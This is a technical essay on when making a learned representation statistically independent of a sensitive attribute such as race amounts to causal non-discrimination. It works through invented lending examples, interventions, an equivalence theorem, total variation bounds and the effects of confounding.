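# When independence of a learned representation from a sensitive attribute amounts to causal non-discrimination

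## Fair representations, causal models and the question that joins them

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that alters people's data before anyone uses them for a decision. The altered data should still be useful for prediction but carry no information about a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the decision should not depend. For example, a lender might have one team train a function, the encoder, that turns a loan applicant's data X into a list of numbers Z, the representation. Other teams, and perhaps outside firms, then write the rules that decide who gets a loan, using only Z. Each rule is called a head, a function h that takes Z and returns a score or a decision, h(Z). If A is race, the first team wants Z to have the same distribution among applicants of every race. Statisticians call this independence and write it Z ⊥ A.

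Deleting the race column does not work, though it would be much easier than learning a fair representation. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute the failure to redundant encodings, meaning that other features in the data predict the missing one. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, mention zip codes, language use and school grades, which are useful for prediction but are also partial clues to race or gender.

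Making Z independent of the sensitive attribute deals with every such clue at once, and with every future head. If Z has the same distribution in each group, so does anything computed from Z alone. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, state this explicitly for risk scores and for yes-or-no decisions made by comparing a score with a threshold. The lender therefore does not have to inspect the heads, or even know what they will predict.

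The guarantee holds only if the head receives Z alone, so a firm loses it by joining Z back to a file of home addresses. The independence must also be complete, because a representation can be uncorrelated with race and still reveal it through some non-linear pattern. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example from income prediction on Alabama data. Three kinds of classifier served as heads on several representations, one of which came from a method that removes only linear correlation with the sensitive attribute. That method did best with the linear classifier.

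### Where the idea came from

The approach dates from Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, who imagined two parties. An impartial one builds the mapping from people to representations, and a vendor, who cares about accuracy, may classify people only from what the mapping returns. Their encoder assigned each person, with certain probabilities, to one of K prototypes, which are reference points in the space of the data. The fairness condition was that a random member of either group should land on each prototype with the same probability:

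P(Z = k | A = 1) = P(Z = k | A = 0) for every k.

Training minimized a weighted sum of three terms: the difference between the groups' average assignment probabilities, the error in reconstructing X from Z, and the error in predicting the outcome. Equal average probabilities led to equal average predictions because the predictions were linear in the assignment probabilities. With a non-linear prediction head, this would not be guaranteed. One of the test sets covered 1,000 German bank account holders, grouped by credit class.

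Two papers from 2015 tried to match the whole distribution of Z across groups. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) trained a second neural network, the adversary, to recover the sensitive attribute from Z, while training the encoder to make the adversary fail. A constant Z would make any adversary fail but would be useless, so they too kept terms for reconstruction and prediction. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) instead added a penalty on the distance between the groups' distributions of Z. They measured this distance with maximum mean discrepancy, which, with a suitable kernel and enough data, is zero only when the distributions coincide.

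In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) return to the commercial setting, in which a data owner sells representations to vendors. The owner worries that some buyers will be indifferent to fairness and others will actively want to discriminate. The adversary used in training represents the second kind of buyer. Madras and colleagues proved that, for any yes-or-no classifier built on the representation, the difference between the groups' approval rates is at most the score of the best possible adversary. A weak adversary therefore leads the owner to underestimate how much a determined buyer could discriminate.

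Reuse is still the main appeal of fair representations. *KINDER* (2026) observes that developers often reuse representations for tasks and heads that nobody anticipated during training, and that a fairness constraint tuned to one task may not transfer to another.

### What independence secures for the decision

Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Ŷ = 1 for an applicant whom the head approves. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

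P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

If Z is independent of A, every head satisfies demographic parity. Parikh and colleagues point out that guaranteeing equalized odds for every head instead requires Z to have the same distribution across groups among those who would repay, and also among those who would default.

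Demographic parity had early critics. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, note that a lender could satisfy it by approving the same percentage of each group, even if those approved were qualified in one group and unqualified in the other. It also forbids the perfect predictor Ŷ = Y whenever the groups repay at different rates. Equalized odds appealed to Hardt and colleagues in large part because it allows that predictor.

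Another result in the same paper matters more here. Both criteria depend only on the joint distribution of A, Y and Ŷ, and Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious. They show that two situations can share that joint distribution even though the variables depend on one another in different ways and people might well judge one situation fair and the other unfair. No oblivious test can distinguish the two situations, so telling them apart also requires some account of how the data were generated.

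### A causal model of the lender's data

A structural causal model is such an account. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that bears on it. Let X now be just the applicant's income, and let C be the district where the applicant was born. A model for the lender could read:

- C = N_C
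- A = f_A(C, N_A)
- X = f_X(A, C, N_X)
- Z = e(X)

The N's are the noise terms and e is the encoder. (If the encoder also receives race, the last equation becomes Z = e(X, A).) The first three equations describe the world and the lender has to accept them, but it can choose the fourth. Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, similarly describe representation learning as adding a variable to a causal model and learning its equation.

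Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a causal graph, here with arrows C → A, C → X, A → X and X → Z. Race (A) affects the representation (Z) along the causal path A → X → Z, for instance because employers pay members of one group less. Race and the representation are also connected through A ← C → X → Z, because the district (C) is a common cause, or confounder, of race and income (X). This second connection is not an effect of race. A path that starts with an arrow pointing into A, as this one does, is called a backdoor path.

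The arrow from district to race means that the make-up of a district fixes the chances that a person born there belongs to a given group, not that moving house changes anyone's race. The district's schools and employers also affect what that person later earns. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) instead uses a template graph that joins the protected attribute to its confounders with a two-headed dashed line, so that it doesn't have to specify which causes which.

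An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the equation for A with the constant a and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow into A, so the backdoor path disappears while the path through income stays. Nobody can intervene on an applicant's race, and it is hard to say what doing so would mean, but the operation is well defined within the model.

Observing a variable's value and setting it by intervention can give very different results, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half the applicants were born in a richer district and half in a poorer one.

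| District of birth | Applicants with A = 1 | High income if A = 0 | High income if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Poorer | 80% | 40% | 30% |

Among applicants with A = 0, four in five were born in the richer district, so the share with a high income is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. Among those with A = 1, one in five was born there, so the share is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%. The observed gap is 28 percentage points.

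If we instead set A by intervention, the districts keep their sizes. Under do(A = 0), everyone has A = 0, so the share with a high income is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%. Under do(A = 1) it is 45%, so the gap is 10 points. The remaining 18 points of the observed gap come from the backdoor path.

The two calculations use the same figures for income within each district and differ only in how they weight the districts:

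- looking: P(X | A = a) = Σ_c P(C = c | A = a) · P(X | A = a, C = c)
- setting: P(X | do(A = a)) = Σ_c P(C = c) · P(X | A = a, C = c)

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) give the general version of this contrast in *Causal Inference*. The second formula is correct here because the district is the only common cause and the lender has recorded it. If there were an unrecorded common cause, the lender could still compute the 28 points but generally could not compute the 10.

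How realistic this is for credit is open to dispute. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) uses a structural causal model for credit scoring and assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that the model omits no common cause. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) builds its credit graph around unmeasured factors such as neighbourhood disinvestment, which lowers savings, and biased property appraisals, which raise the denial rate. These factors affect applicants' finances and the lender's decision, but not race. The two graphs therefore differ on whether hidden common causes exist, and neither has one in the district's position in the example above. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the difficulty of defining a causal graph as a common limitation of causal fairness measures.

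### Three readings of one sentence

With the model in hand, the phrase "Z does not depend on A" turns out to have at least three meanings.

- Statistical independence: among the applicants as they come, Z has the same distribution in every racial group.
- Interventional invariance: the distribution of Z under do(A = a) is the same for every value a.
- Counterfactual invariance: each individual applicant would have had the same Z whatever value A had been set to.

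Wang and colleagues use a coin flip to distinguish the last two, which are easy to confuse. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting the flip correctly, and you guess heads and lose. As a policy, guessing heads is worth as much as guessing tails, so the interventional effect of the guess is zero. But on that flip, guessing tails would have won you $10,000. Similarly, setting race to another value might raise Z for some applicants and lower it for others without changing its overall distribution.

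Writers on fair representations easily slip from the first, statistical reading to a causal one. Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, define a fair representation as one that is independent of A, then describe the predictions built on it as "uninfluenced by factor A", which is a causal description based on a purely statistical definition. Chevalley and colleagues define invariance causally, as the sensitive attribute having no total causal effect on the representation, a condition equivalent to interventional invariance. They can enforce it by matching the representation's distribution across the observed groups because nothing causes the attribute in their graph, so observing the attribute and intervening on it give the same distribution. In the lender's graph, the district causes the attribute, so the two distributions may differ.

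An applicant who complains of discrimination usually means that the lender would have answered differently for someone of another race, or for the same applicant had their race been different, rather than that distributions differ across a pool of applicants. The second version of the complaint is close to counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) summarizes it as a demand for consistent predictions under interventions on protected attributes. The lender's encoder, however, learned from observational data. Without further assumptions, such data can confirm at most the statistical reading, that the representation is independent of race. When does a representation that satisfies this reading also satisfy the other two?

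## Invariance under interventions and the total causal effect

Whether an encoder achieves interventional invariance depends on the causal model, which the lender may know only in part. Suppose for now that the lender knows the full model and can compute the distribution of Z under do(A = a) for every a. What would invariance then guarantee about decisions that others base on Z?

### Defining the effect

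A causal effect is a comparison between interventions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, define the total causal effect on an outcome y of changing A from a to a′ as

P(y | do(A = a′)) − P(y | do(A = a)).

The effect is "total" because it includes the influence of a change in A along every causal path to the outcome. Wu and colleagues sort causal fairness criteria by which paths they include and which facts about a person they take as given. A criterion based on the total effect includes all paths and takes no facts as given, so it describes the whole population. Counterfactual fairness also includes all paths, but takes the person's race and other attributes as given.

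For a yes-or-no decision about two groups, this one difference is enough to describe the total effect, because any rise in the chance of a yes means an equal fall in the chance of a no. But a representation may have thousands of possible values, and the lender may record more than two races. Race therefore has no total effect on Z if and only if the difference is zero for every value of Z and every pair of races.

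The standard definition replaces all these comparisons with a single test of independence, in which a hypothetical lottery assigns each applicant's race. Formally, the equation for A becomes A = Ñ, where Ñ is a random variable independent of all the other noise terms. A has a total causal effect on Z if and only if A and Z are statistically dependent under some such lottery. As in a randomized trial, the lottery makes race independent of the district of birth, so any remaining association between race and Z must be an effect of race.

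Chevalley and colleagues adopt this definition of the total causal effect and call a representation invariant to A if and only if A has no such effect on it. However, the version they print has its indices swapped, so it randomizes the effect instead of the cause. Randomizing Z would cut it off from income, race and everything else that feeds into it. Z would then be independent of A for any encoder, so even one that copied race would count as invariant. This must be a slip, because they randomize the sensitive attribute when they apply the definition.

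### The equivalence theorem

Let A take finitely many values, and write P_a for the distribution of Z under do(A = a). The absence of a total causal effect of A on Z is equivalent to each of these statements:

- P_a is the same for every a.
- Z ⊥ A under a lottery that gives every value of A a positive chance.
- Z has the same distribution under every lottery.
- For every head h, the distribution of h(Z) under do(A = a) is the same for every a.

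The proof rests on one fact about lotteries. Let U stand for all the noise terms in the model other than the one for A, including any randomness in the encoder. Solving the equations in order turns Z into a function of race and this noise, Z = g(A, U). Under do(A = a), Z is therefore g(a, U). Under a lottery, A is independent of U, so learning that an applicant drew a tells us nothing about that applicant's U. Among the applicants who drew a, Z is again distributed as g(a, U). Hence, for every a with a positive chance,

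P_lottery(Z | A = a) = P_a(Z).

The same argument does not work for the applicants in the lender's files, because their race carries information about U through their district of birth.

If the lottery assigns a with probability q(a), averaging over its results gives a second formula:

P_lottery(Z) = Σ_a q(a) · P_a(Z).

If P_a is the same for every a, then by the first formula Z has the same distribution whichever value the lottery assigned, so Z and A are independent. This holds under every lottery, so there is no total causal effect. Conversely, if there is no total causal effect, Z and A are independent under every lottery, including one that gives each value a positive chance. Under that lottery, independence makes the left-hand side of the first formula, and therefore P_a, the same for every a. Each value needs a positive chance because a lottery between only two races would give no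 information about a third race.

The second formula implies that Z has the same distribution under every lottery exactly when all the P_a are equal. If they are equal, mixing them in any proportions gives that same distribution. Conversely, a lottery that assigns the value a with certainty gives Z the distribution P_a, so if Z has the same distribution under every lottery, all the P_a are equal.

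With two groups, comparing two lotteries is enough if they assign A = 1 with different probabilities q and q′. The distributions of Z under them differ by (q − q′)(P_1 − P_0), which is zero only if P_1 = P_0. With three groups, two different lotteries can give the same distribution of Z even when the group affects Z. Suppose that Z is binary and equals 1 with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the group assigned. A lottery that always assigns the middle group and one that picks evenly between the other two both make Z equal to 1 half the time. Chevalley and colleagues therefore require the distribution of Z to be constant over all randomizations of A, which they note is equivalent to requiring it to be constant over all fixed values of A.

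The remaining part of the proof concerns the heads. The chance that h(Z) falls in a set B is the chance that Z takes one of the values that h sends into B. If P_a is the same for every a, so is this chance. Conversely, suppose that P_a and P_a′ differ. Then they give different probabilities to some set S of values of Z. A head that approves an applicant exactly when Z is in S has different approval rates under do(A = a) and do(A = a′), so race affects it. This completes the proof. It also shows that testing every yes-or-no head would be enough, because if race affects none of them, it cannot affect scores or more elaborate outputs either.

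In the lender's invented figures, 55% of applicants have a high income under do(A = 0) and 45% under do(A = 1). An encoder that receives both income and race can make Z invariant by relabelling as "low" a random two in every eleven high-income applicants with A = 0. The share labelled "high" under do(A = 0) is then 55% × 9/11 = 45%, the same as under do(A = 1), so A has no total effect on Z or on the output of any head that uses only Z. In the lender's files, the shares labelled "high" still differ, at about 52% for A = 0 and 36% for A = 1, because the district of birth still links race to income.

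### The constant need not match the data

Invariance means that the distributions of Z under the various interventions are the same. They need not match the distribution of Z in the lender's files, though some accounts of causal effects assume that they do. *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (2024) describes the total effect of X on Y as the difference between the distribution of Y when someone manipulates X and when X takes its natural course. The paper applies this to the function xor, which returns 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. When the inputs are independent fair coins, the output is also a fair coin, and it remains one if someone sets either input by hand. The two distributions are the same, so this definition, like the theorem, gives no total effect.

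The two tests can disagree if the inputs are related. Suppose that half of all applicants were born in district 0 and half in district 1, and that each applicant's group A equals their district of birth C. Let the encoder receive A and C and return Z = A xor C. Every applicant in the lender's files then has Z = 0. But applicants from district 1 get Z = 1 under do(A = 0), and applicants from district 0 get Z = 1 under do(A = 1).

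| | Share with Z = 1 |
|---|---|
| Lender's files | 0% |
| do(A = 0) | 50% |
| do(A = 1) | 50% |

Race has no total effect on Z, since Z has the same distribution whichever race the intervention assigns. Yet a lender who compared either intervention with its files would report a large effect. The example does not depend on perfect segregation. If race matches the district for only 90% of applicants, Z = 1 for 10% of each group in the files but for 50% of applicants under either intervention.

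Z changes here because the intervention breaks the link between race and district, as any intervention on race would. To detect discrimination between races, the lender should therefore compare two interventions on race with each other.

Comparing interventions with the data detects every total effect, because if two interventions give different distributions of Z, at least one of them must differ from the data. But the comparison can also indicate a total effect where there is none, because the interventions can all give the same distribution and still differ from the data. When they all agree, a lottery that assigns each race with the same frequency as in the data gives that distribution too. It need not match the data, because the lottery does not preserve the association between race and district. In the example, a fair coin reproduces the racial make-up of the applicants exactly and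 still gives half of them Z = 1. If race is unconfounded, the data are as good as the results of a lottery, so interventions that agree with one another also agree with the data.

Measures of information can have the same problem. In *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) study causal information gain, which is the entropy of a variable as observed (the uncertainty about its value, in bits) minus the average entropy that remains after an intervention on another variable. They prove that the gain can be negative. In the example with A = C, Z has an entropy of 0 bits in the files and 1 bit under either intervention, so the gain is −1 bit even though race has no total effect. If we start instead from the entropy of Z under the lottery, the gain here is zero. In general, this modified quantity is the mutual information between A and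 Z in the randomized model, which is zero exactly when they are independent.

These differences reflect some vagueness about the baseline against which an effect counts as a change. The philosopher James Woodward defined X as a total cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) calls this formulation ambiguous and takes "change" to mean a difference between two interventions, with every variable that is not downstream of X fixed at some value. On that reading, race is a total cause of Z in the xor example, since changing race from 0 to 1 for an applicant from district 0 changes Z from 0 to 1. By contrast, the 2024 paper on transfer entropy finds a direct effect without a total one hard to interpret, and proposes to count a direct effect only if changing the variable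 matters whichever of the other variables are held fixed. With independent coin flips as inputs, xor would then have no direct effect either.

In the lender example, the disagreement is over whether to judge discrimination by race's effect on each applicant or on the population as a whole. Race affects Z for every applicant, but in opposite directions in the two districts, so the changes cancel out in the population. The total effect defined by the lottery measures only the net change.

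### Which heads are safe

Like statistical independence, invariance carries over from Z to the decision of any head that receives only Z, even if the head adds independent randomness. But if the head also receives race, or another effect of race such as the applicant's savings, race can affect the decision without passing through Z.

Less obviously, an input that race does not affect can be just as harmful. Suppose again that Z = A xor C, with half the applicants born in each district. Race has no effect on the district of birth, C, and no total effect on Z. But a head that receives both can recover the applicant's race, since A = Z xor C. It could then approve everyone under do(A = 0) and no one under do(A = 1). A firm could buy the two inputs from different suppliers, each of whom could truthfully say that race has no total effect on what it sells.

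The condition must therefore hold for all of the head's inputs jointly. A head that receives Z and further data W is safe when the joint distribution of (Z, W) is the same under every do(A = a), and it is not enough for the distributions of Z and W to be invariant separately.

Invariance is necessary only if every possible head must be unaffected by the sensitive attribute. Suppose Z consists of two numbers, Z1, which is a copy of race, and Z2, which race does not affect. This representation is not invariant, but a head that uses only Z2 is unaffected by race. This is consistent with the theorem, since another head could use Z1.

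A lender that writes its own heads can therefore impose the condition on the prediction rather than on the representation. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) do this in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, using a criterion from Babak Salimi and colleagues. The criterion requires the prediction to have the same distribution under do(A = a) and do(A = a′) when a further intervention fixes any "admissible" attributes, meaning those through which the sensitive attribute may legitimately act. If there are no admissible attributes, it requires A to have no total effect on the prediction. Zuo and colleagues observe that a predictor satisfies the criterion automatically if it uses only admissible attributes and variables that are not downstream of A, which is why the head that reads Z2 is safe.

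Many useful variables are downstream of race or sex, and Zuo and colleagues report that discarding them, as that recipe requires, makes predictions notably less accurate. They therefore let the predictor use every observed variable and add to its training loss a penalty on the difference between the distributions of its predictions under the two interventions. The resulting guarantee covers only that predictor, so someone who trained a new head on the same inputs would have to apply the penalty again.

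Whether the lender needs an invariant representation depends on who will write the heads. If outside firms will write them and the lender cannot inspect their work, only an invariant representation protects applicants against every possible head. If the lender will use a single head of its own design, invariance may discard useful information without improving fairness, as measured by the total effect on the decision.

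### Why a zero average is too weak

Applied work often summarizes a causal effect by the difference in averages, E[Z | do(A = 1)] − E[Z | do(A = 0)]. Wang and colleagues describe this average causal effect as the main quantity of interest in many empirical studies, but when Z is a representation, it can leave out almost all of A's effect on Z.

Suppose that Z = 0 for everyone under do(A = 0), while under do(A = 1) it is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The average of Z is 0 in both cases, so the average causal effect of A on Z is zero. But the head h(z) = |z|, where 1 means approval, rejects everyone under do(A = 0) and approves everyone under do(A = 1), which is the largest effect a head can have. A head that approves applicants with Z above 0.5 approves 0% of them under do(A = 0) and 50% under do(A = 1).

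If the average effect on Z is zero, the average effect on any linear score, such as 3z + 2, is also zero. This is no longer guaranteed once someone applies a threshold to turn the score into a decision.

Simoes and colleagues make the same objection to using the average causal effect to measure how much control one variable has over another, because an intervention can reduce the uncertainty about an outcome without changing its average. In the example, the entropy of Z is 0 bits under one intervention and 1 bit under the other, so comparing entropies would reveal the effect. But different distributions can also have the same entropy. Elsewhere in their paper, the outcome is the sum of two fair coins, X and N. Setting X to 0 makes the outcome 0 or 1, and setting X to 1 makes it 1 or 2. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases while the average rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so comparing entropies would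 miss an effect that comparing averages would reveal.

Quantile effects describe more of the distribution. Wang and colleagues define the quantile treatment effect as the difference between the same quantile, say the 25th percentile, under the two interventions. In the example with Z = ±1, the 25th percentile falls from 0 to −1 and the 75th rises from 0 to +1. If Z is a single number, invariance is equivalent to a zero effect at every quantile. They caution that these are effects on the population and may not be experienced by any particular person.

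Most representations are lists of numbers, and checking each number separately can miss an effect of race on the list as a whole. Suppose Z consists of two coin flips, each fair under both interventions. The flips always match under do(A = 0) and never match under do(A = 1). Race then has no effect on the distribution of either flip, but a classifier that approves applicants whose flips match will approve everyone under do(A = 0) and no one under do(A = 1).

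Allowing only simple heads, such as those that approve when a weighted sum of the numbers in Z exceeds a threshold, does not avoid this. No such head can test whether the coins match, but one can approve only the applicants for whom both coins show 1, which gives approval rates of 50% and 0%. This restriction can make the largest effect smaller, as it does here, but it does not weaken the condition for race to have no effect on any head. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all weighted sums together determine the distribution of Z, so if race has no effect on any head of this kind, Z must be invariant.

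A zero average effect on h(Z) for every yes-or-no head h amounts to invariance, because the average of such a head is its approval rate. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) gives a practical reason to work with the whole distribution under an intervention: anyone who can work it out from the available data can also work out any comparison based on it. The paper adds that an average is sometimes recoverable when the distribution is not. A lender who could recover only the average of Z could check whether race changes it, but would learn little about the decisions.

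### When the effect is small but not zero

Training rarely makes two distributions exactly equal, so the lender also needs to know how much harm a small difference can do. A convenient measure is the total variation distance:

d(P_0, P_1) = ½ Σ_z |P_1(z) − P_0(z)|.

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no values in common. It also equals the largest total effect of A on any yes-or-no decision head.

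To see why, take a head that approves when Z is in a set S. The effect of race on its approval rate is the sum of P_1(z) − P_0(z) over the values in S. This sum is largest when S contains every value for which the difference is positive and none for which it is negative. Both distributions add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones add up to d, half the sum of the absolute differences. Choosing the negative ones instead gives an effect of −d. If a head decides some cases at random, its effect is an average of the effects of heads of this kind, so it also lies between −d and d.

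For instance, let Z have three values:

| Value of Z | do(A = 0) | do(A = 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

The distance is ½ (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. The head that approves only applicants with Z = 3 produces a gap of this size, with approval rates of 20% and 40%, and so does the head that approves only those with Z = 1, with rates of 50% and 30%. But a head that approves applicants with Z = 1 or Z = 3 approves 70% under both interventions. An auditor who tested only that head would find no effect, although another firm could use the same representation to produce a gap of 20 percentage points.

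The bound also applies to heads that return an amount. If a head offers loans of between $0 and $10,000, race can change the average offer by at most 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000. A head that offers the full amount when Z = 3 and nothing otherwise reaches this limit. If there are more than two groups, the bound uses the largest distance between any pair.

Zuo and colleagues call a predictor ε-approximately fair if, for every possible prediction, its probabilities under the two interventions differ by at most ε. When there are no admissible attributes, a total variation distance of at most ε guarantees this for every head on Z, because whether h(Z) equals a given prediction is a yes-or-no question about Z. Showing that one head is ε-approximately fair does not show that the others are.

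The guarantee concerns differences in percentage points, which may be a poor guide when approvals are rare. A distance of 0.02 allows a head to approve 1% of applicants under one intervention and 3% under the other. Race would then triple the chance of approval, which most people would consider unfair.

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, use the same distance to compare the observed groups, without interventions. They call a representation α-fair if the distance between the groups' distributions of Z is at most α, which also limits the gap in approval rates to α for every head. They also show that if the distance is exactly α, the best possible classifier for predicting the sensitive attribute from Z has an average accuracy of ½ + α/2 across the two groups. The causal version replaces the observed groups with groups created by randomly assigning the sensitive attribute.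 In the three-value example, if a fair coin assigned race, a classifier that saw only Z could predict race correctly at most 60% of the time.

The observed and interventional distances can differ greatly for the same representation. If the lender's encoder outputs the income band unchanged, the observed distance is 0.28 and the interventional distance is 0.10.

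## Statistical independence and the need for an unconfounded attribute

A lender who knows the full causal model can compute the distribution of Z under do(A = a). In practice, a lender has only its records, which show how Z is distributed among applicants who already belong to group a. Most methods for training fair representations make these observed distributions equal across groups. Whether this also removes race's total effect depends on how P(Z | A = a) relates to P(Z | do(A = a)).

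### When observing can replace intervening

As before, write Z = g(A, U), where U stands for all the noise terms other than the one for A. Then:

- P(Z | do(A = a)) is the distribution of g(a, U) among all applicants.
- P(Z | A = a) is the distribution of g(a, U) among applicants whose race is a.

The function is the same in both lines, and only the mix of people differs. If A is independent of U, the mix is the same too, so

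P(Z | A = a) = P(Z | do(A = a)) for every a.

In that case, Z has the same distribution in every observed group exactly when it has the same distribution under every intervention. Z ⊥ A then holds if and only if race has no total effect on Z, by the equivalence theorem.

A and U can be dependent for two reasons. A common cause may create a backdoor path between race and Z, as the district of birth does. The files may also omit people in a way that depends both on race and on something else related to Z. If neither links A to Z, the attribute is unconfounded.

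The derivation requires less than full independence of A and U. It is enough that, for each a, the value Z would take under do(A = a) is independent of A. Statisticians call this condition ignorability. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), which deals with fairness audits in law, describes ignorability as independence between the sensitive attribute and the outcome, given the observed variables. Taken literally, that description would rule out any direct effect of the attribute on the outcome. Ignorability applies to the values Z would take under each intervention, so it still allows race to affect Z.

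Whether the condition holds also depends on the encoder. Race may be confounded with income but not with a Z that ignores income. A lender who wants the guarantee before training, for any encoder that might result, needs race to be unconfounded with everything the encoder receives. Each group must also appear in the lender's files, P(A = a) > 0, because otherwise the lender has no data on that group. This is the simplest form of the positivity assumption.

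An unconfounded attribute is sufficient, but not necessary, for independence and a zero total effect to coincide. In the earlier example where Z = A xor C and race matches the district for 90% of applicants, Z is independent of race and race has no total effect on Z, even though race is confounded and Z is distributed differently in the files than under intervention. But a lender could not tell from the files alone that independence coincided with a zero total effect.

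### How the two come apart

Suppose half the applicants were born in district 0 and half in district 1, and A = 1 for 20% of those from district 0 and 80% of those from district 1. Then 80% of applicants with A = 1 come from district 1, compared with 20% of applicants with A = 0. Let Z be a yes-or-no flag, and suppose a firm approves everyone with Z = 1.

An encoder could ignore race and set Z = 1 with probability 0.25 + 0.5C. Race then has no effect on Z, which equals 1 for half of all applicants whether A is set to 0 or 1. In the files, however, Z equals 1 for 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 35% of applicants with A = 0 and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65% of those with A = 1.

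To make Z independent of race, a lender would need to close this gap of 30 percentage points. If the encoder also receives race, the lender can add 15 points to the probability that Z = 1 for everyone with A = 0 and subtract 15 points for everyone with A = 1. That probability is then 0.4 − 0.3A + 0.5C, which averages 50% in each group.

| Probability that Z = 1 | Files, A = 0 | Files, A = 1 | do(A = 0) | do(A = 1) |
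|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 + 0.5C | 35% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 − 0.3A + 0.5C | 50% | 50% | 65% | 35% |

The correction has created a causal effect where there was none. In either district, an applicant is now 30 percentage points less likely to be approved if A = 1. An audit that compares only the groups' approval rates could not detect this effect.

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) gives a similar invented example, in which a company hires accountants based on a test. Women score higher than men of the same age, but older candidates also score higher, and the women who apply are younger than the men. The two differences cancel exactly, so men and women have the same distribution of test scores and the same hiring rate, even though sex has an effect of 14 percentage points. The paper adds that people might accept this offset if women choose to move to another profession later in life,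 but could reasonably call it unfair if bad treatment drives them out. Similarly, someone who thinks the advantage of district 1 is itself unjust might defend the lender's correction. But they would be defending a policy that treats applicants differently by race, which equal approval rates would not reveal.

Researchers who infer causes from data often assume that exact cancellation does not happen, an assumption called faithfulness. This is reasonable when nobody has tuned the parameters, but training an encoder for independence means tuning them until the gap between the groups disappears, and cancellation is one way to make it disappear. *Causal Fairness Analysis* proves a version of this for linear models with randomly drawn coefficients. It divides the gap into a direct effect of the attribute, an indirect effect through other variables, and a spurious part due to confounding. The most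 accurate linear predictor with no gap almost never has all three equal to zero, so the nonzero parts must cancel.

The lender can still bound the error from confounding. For each group, the distribution of Z in the files and its distribution under the intervention differ only in how they weight the districts. The total variation distance between them is therefore at most the distance between that group's mix of districts and the mix among all applicants. Here that distance is 0.3 for both groups (80% against 50%, and 20% against 50%). If the district is the only source of confounding, the largest effect of race on any head is at most the observed distance between the two groups' distributions of Z plus 0.6. This bound is weak in a segregated country but useful where the groups have similar mixes of districts.

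### Adjusting for the district

If the files record the district, the lender can detect the hidden effect by applying the earlier formula for setting race, which weights each district by its share of all applicants. This procedure, called adjustment, works here because race is effectively random within each district. For the corrected encoder, it gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65% under do(A = 0) and 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35% under do(A = 1).

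Adjustment requires a stronger form of positivity, in which every group appears in every district. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* notes that the assumption fails if any combination of sensitive attribute and covariate has zero probability. If nobody with A = 0 was born in district 1, the files contain no evidence of what such a person's income would be, and the lender has to extrapolate from a model. Segregation therefore makes adjustment both more necessary and more difficult.

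A lender could instead train the encoder so that Z is independent of race within each district, written Z ⊥ A | C. This is sufficient for a zero total effect. If P(Z | A = a, C = c) is the same for every a, so is its average over the districts. But it is not necessary, because opposite effects in two districts can average out:

| Share with Z = 1 | District 0 | District 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 20% | 80% |
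| A = 1 | 40% | 60% |

Setting A to 1 instead of 0 raises the share by 20 points in one district and lowers it by 20 points in the other. Since the districts are the same size, the share is 50% under both interventions. In the files, the share is 32% for A = 0 and 56% for A = 1. This Z is not independent of A in the files as a whole or in either district, yet race has no total effect on it.

I expect most lenders would still prefer the stricter condition, independence within each district. It holds however the districts' sizes change, whereas a zero total effect that depends on averaging no longer holds once more applicants come from one district than from the other. The stricter condition also covers firms that know where applicants were born. The previous section showed that a head that receives both Z and C is safe only if their joint distribution is invariant, which in this model is equivalent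 to independence within each district.

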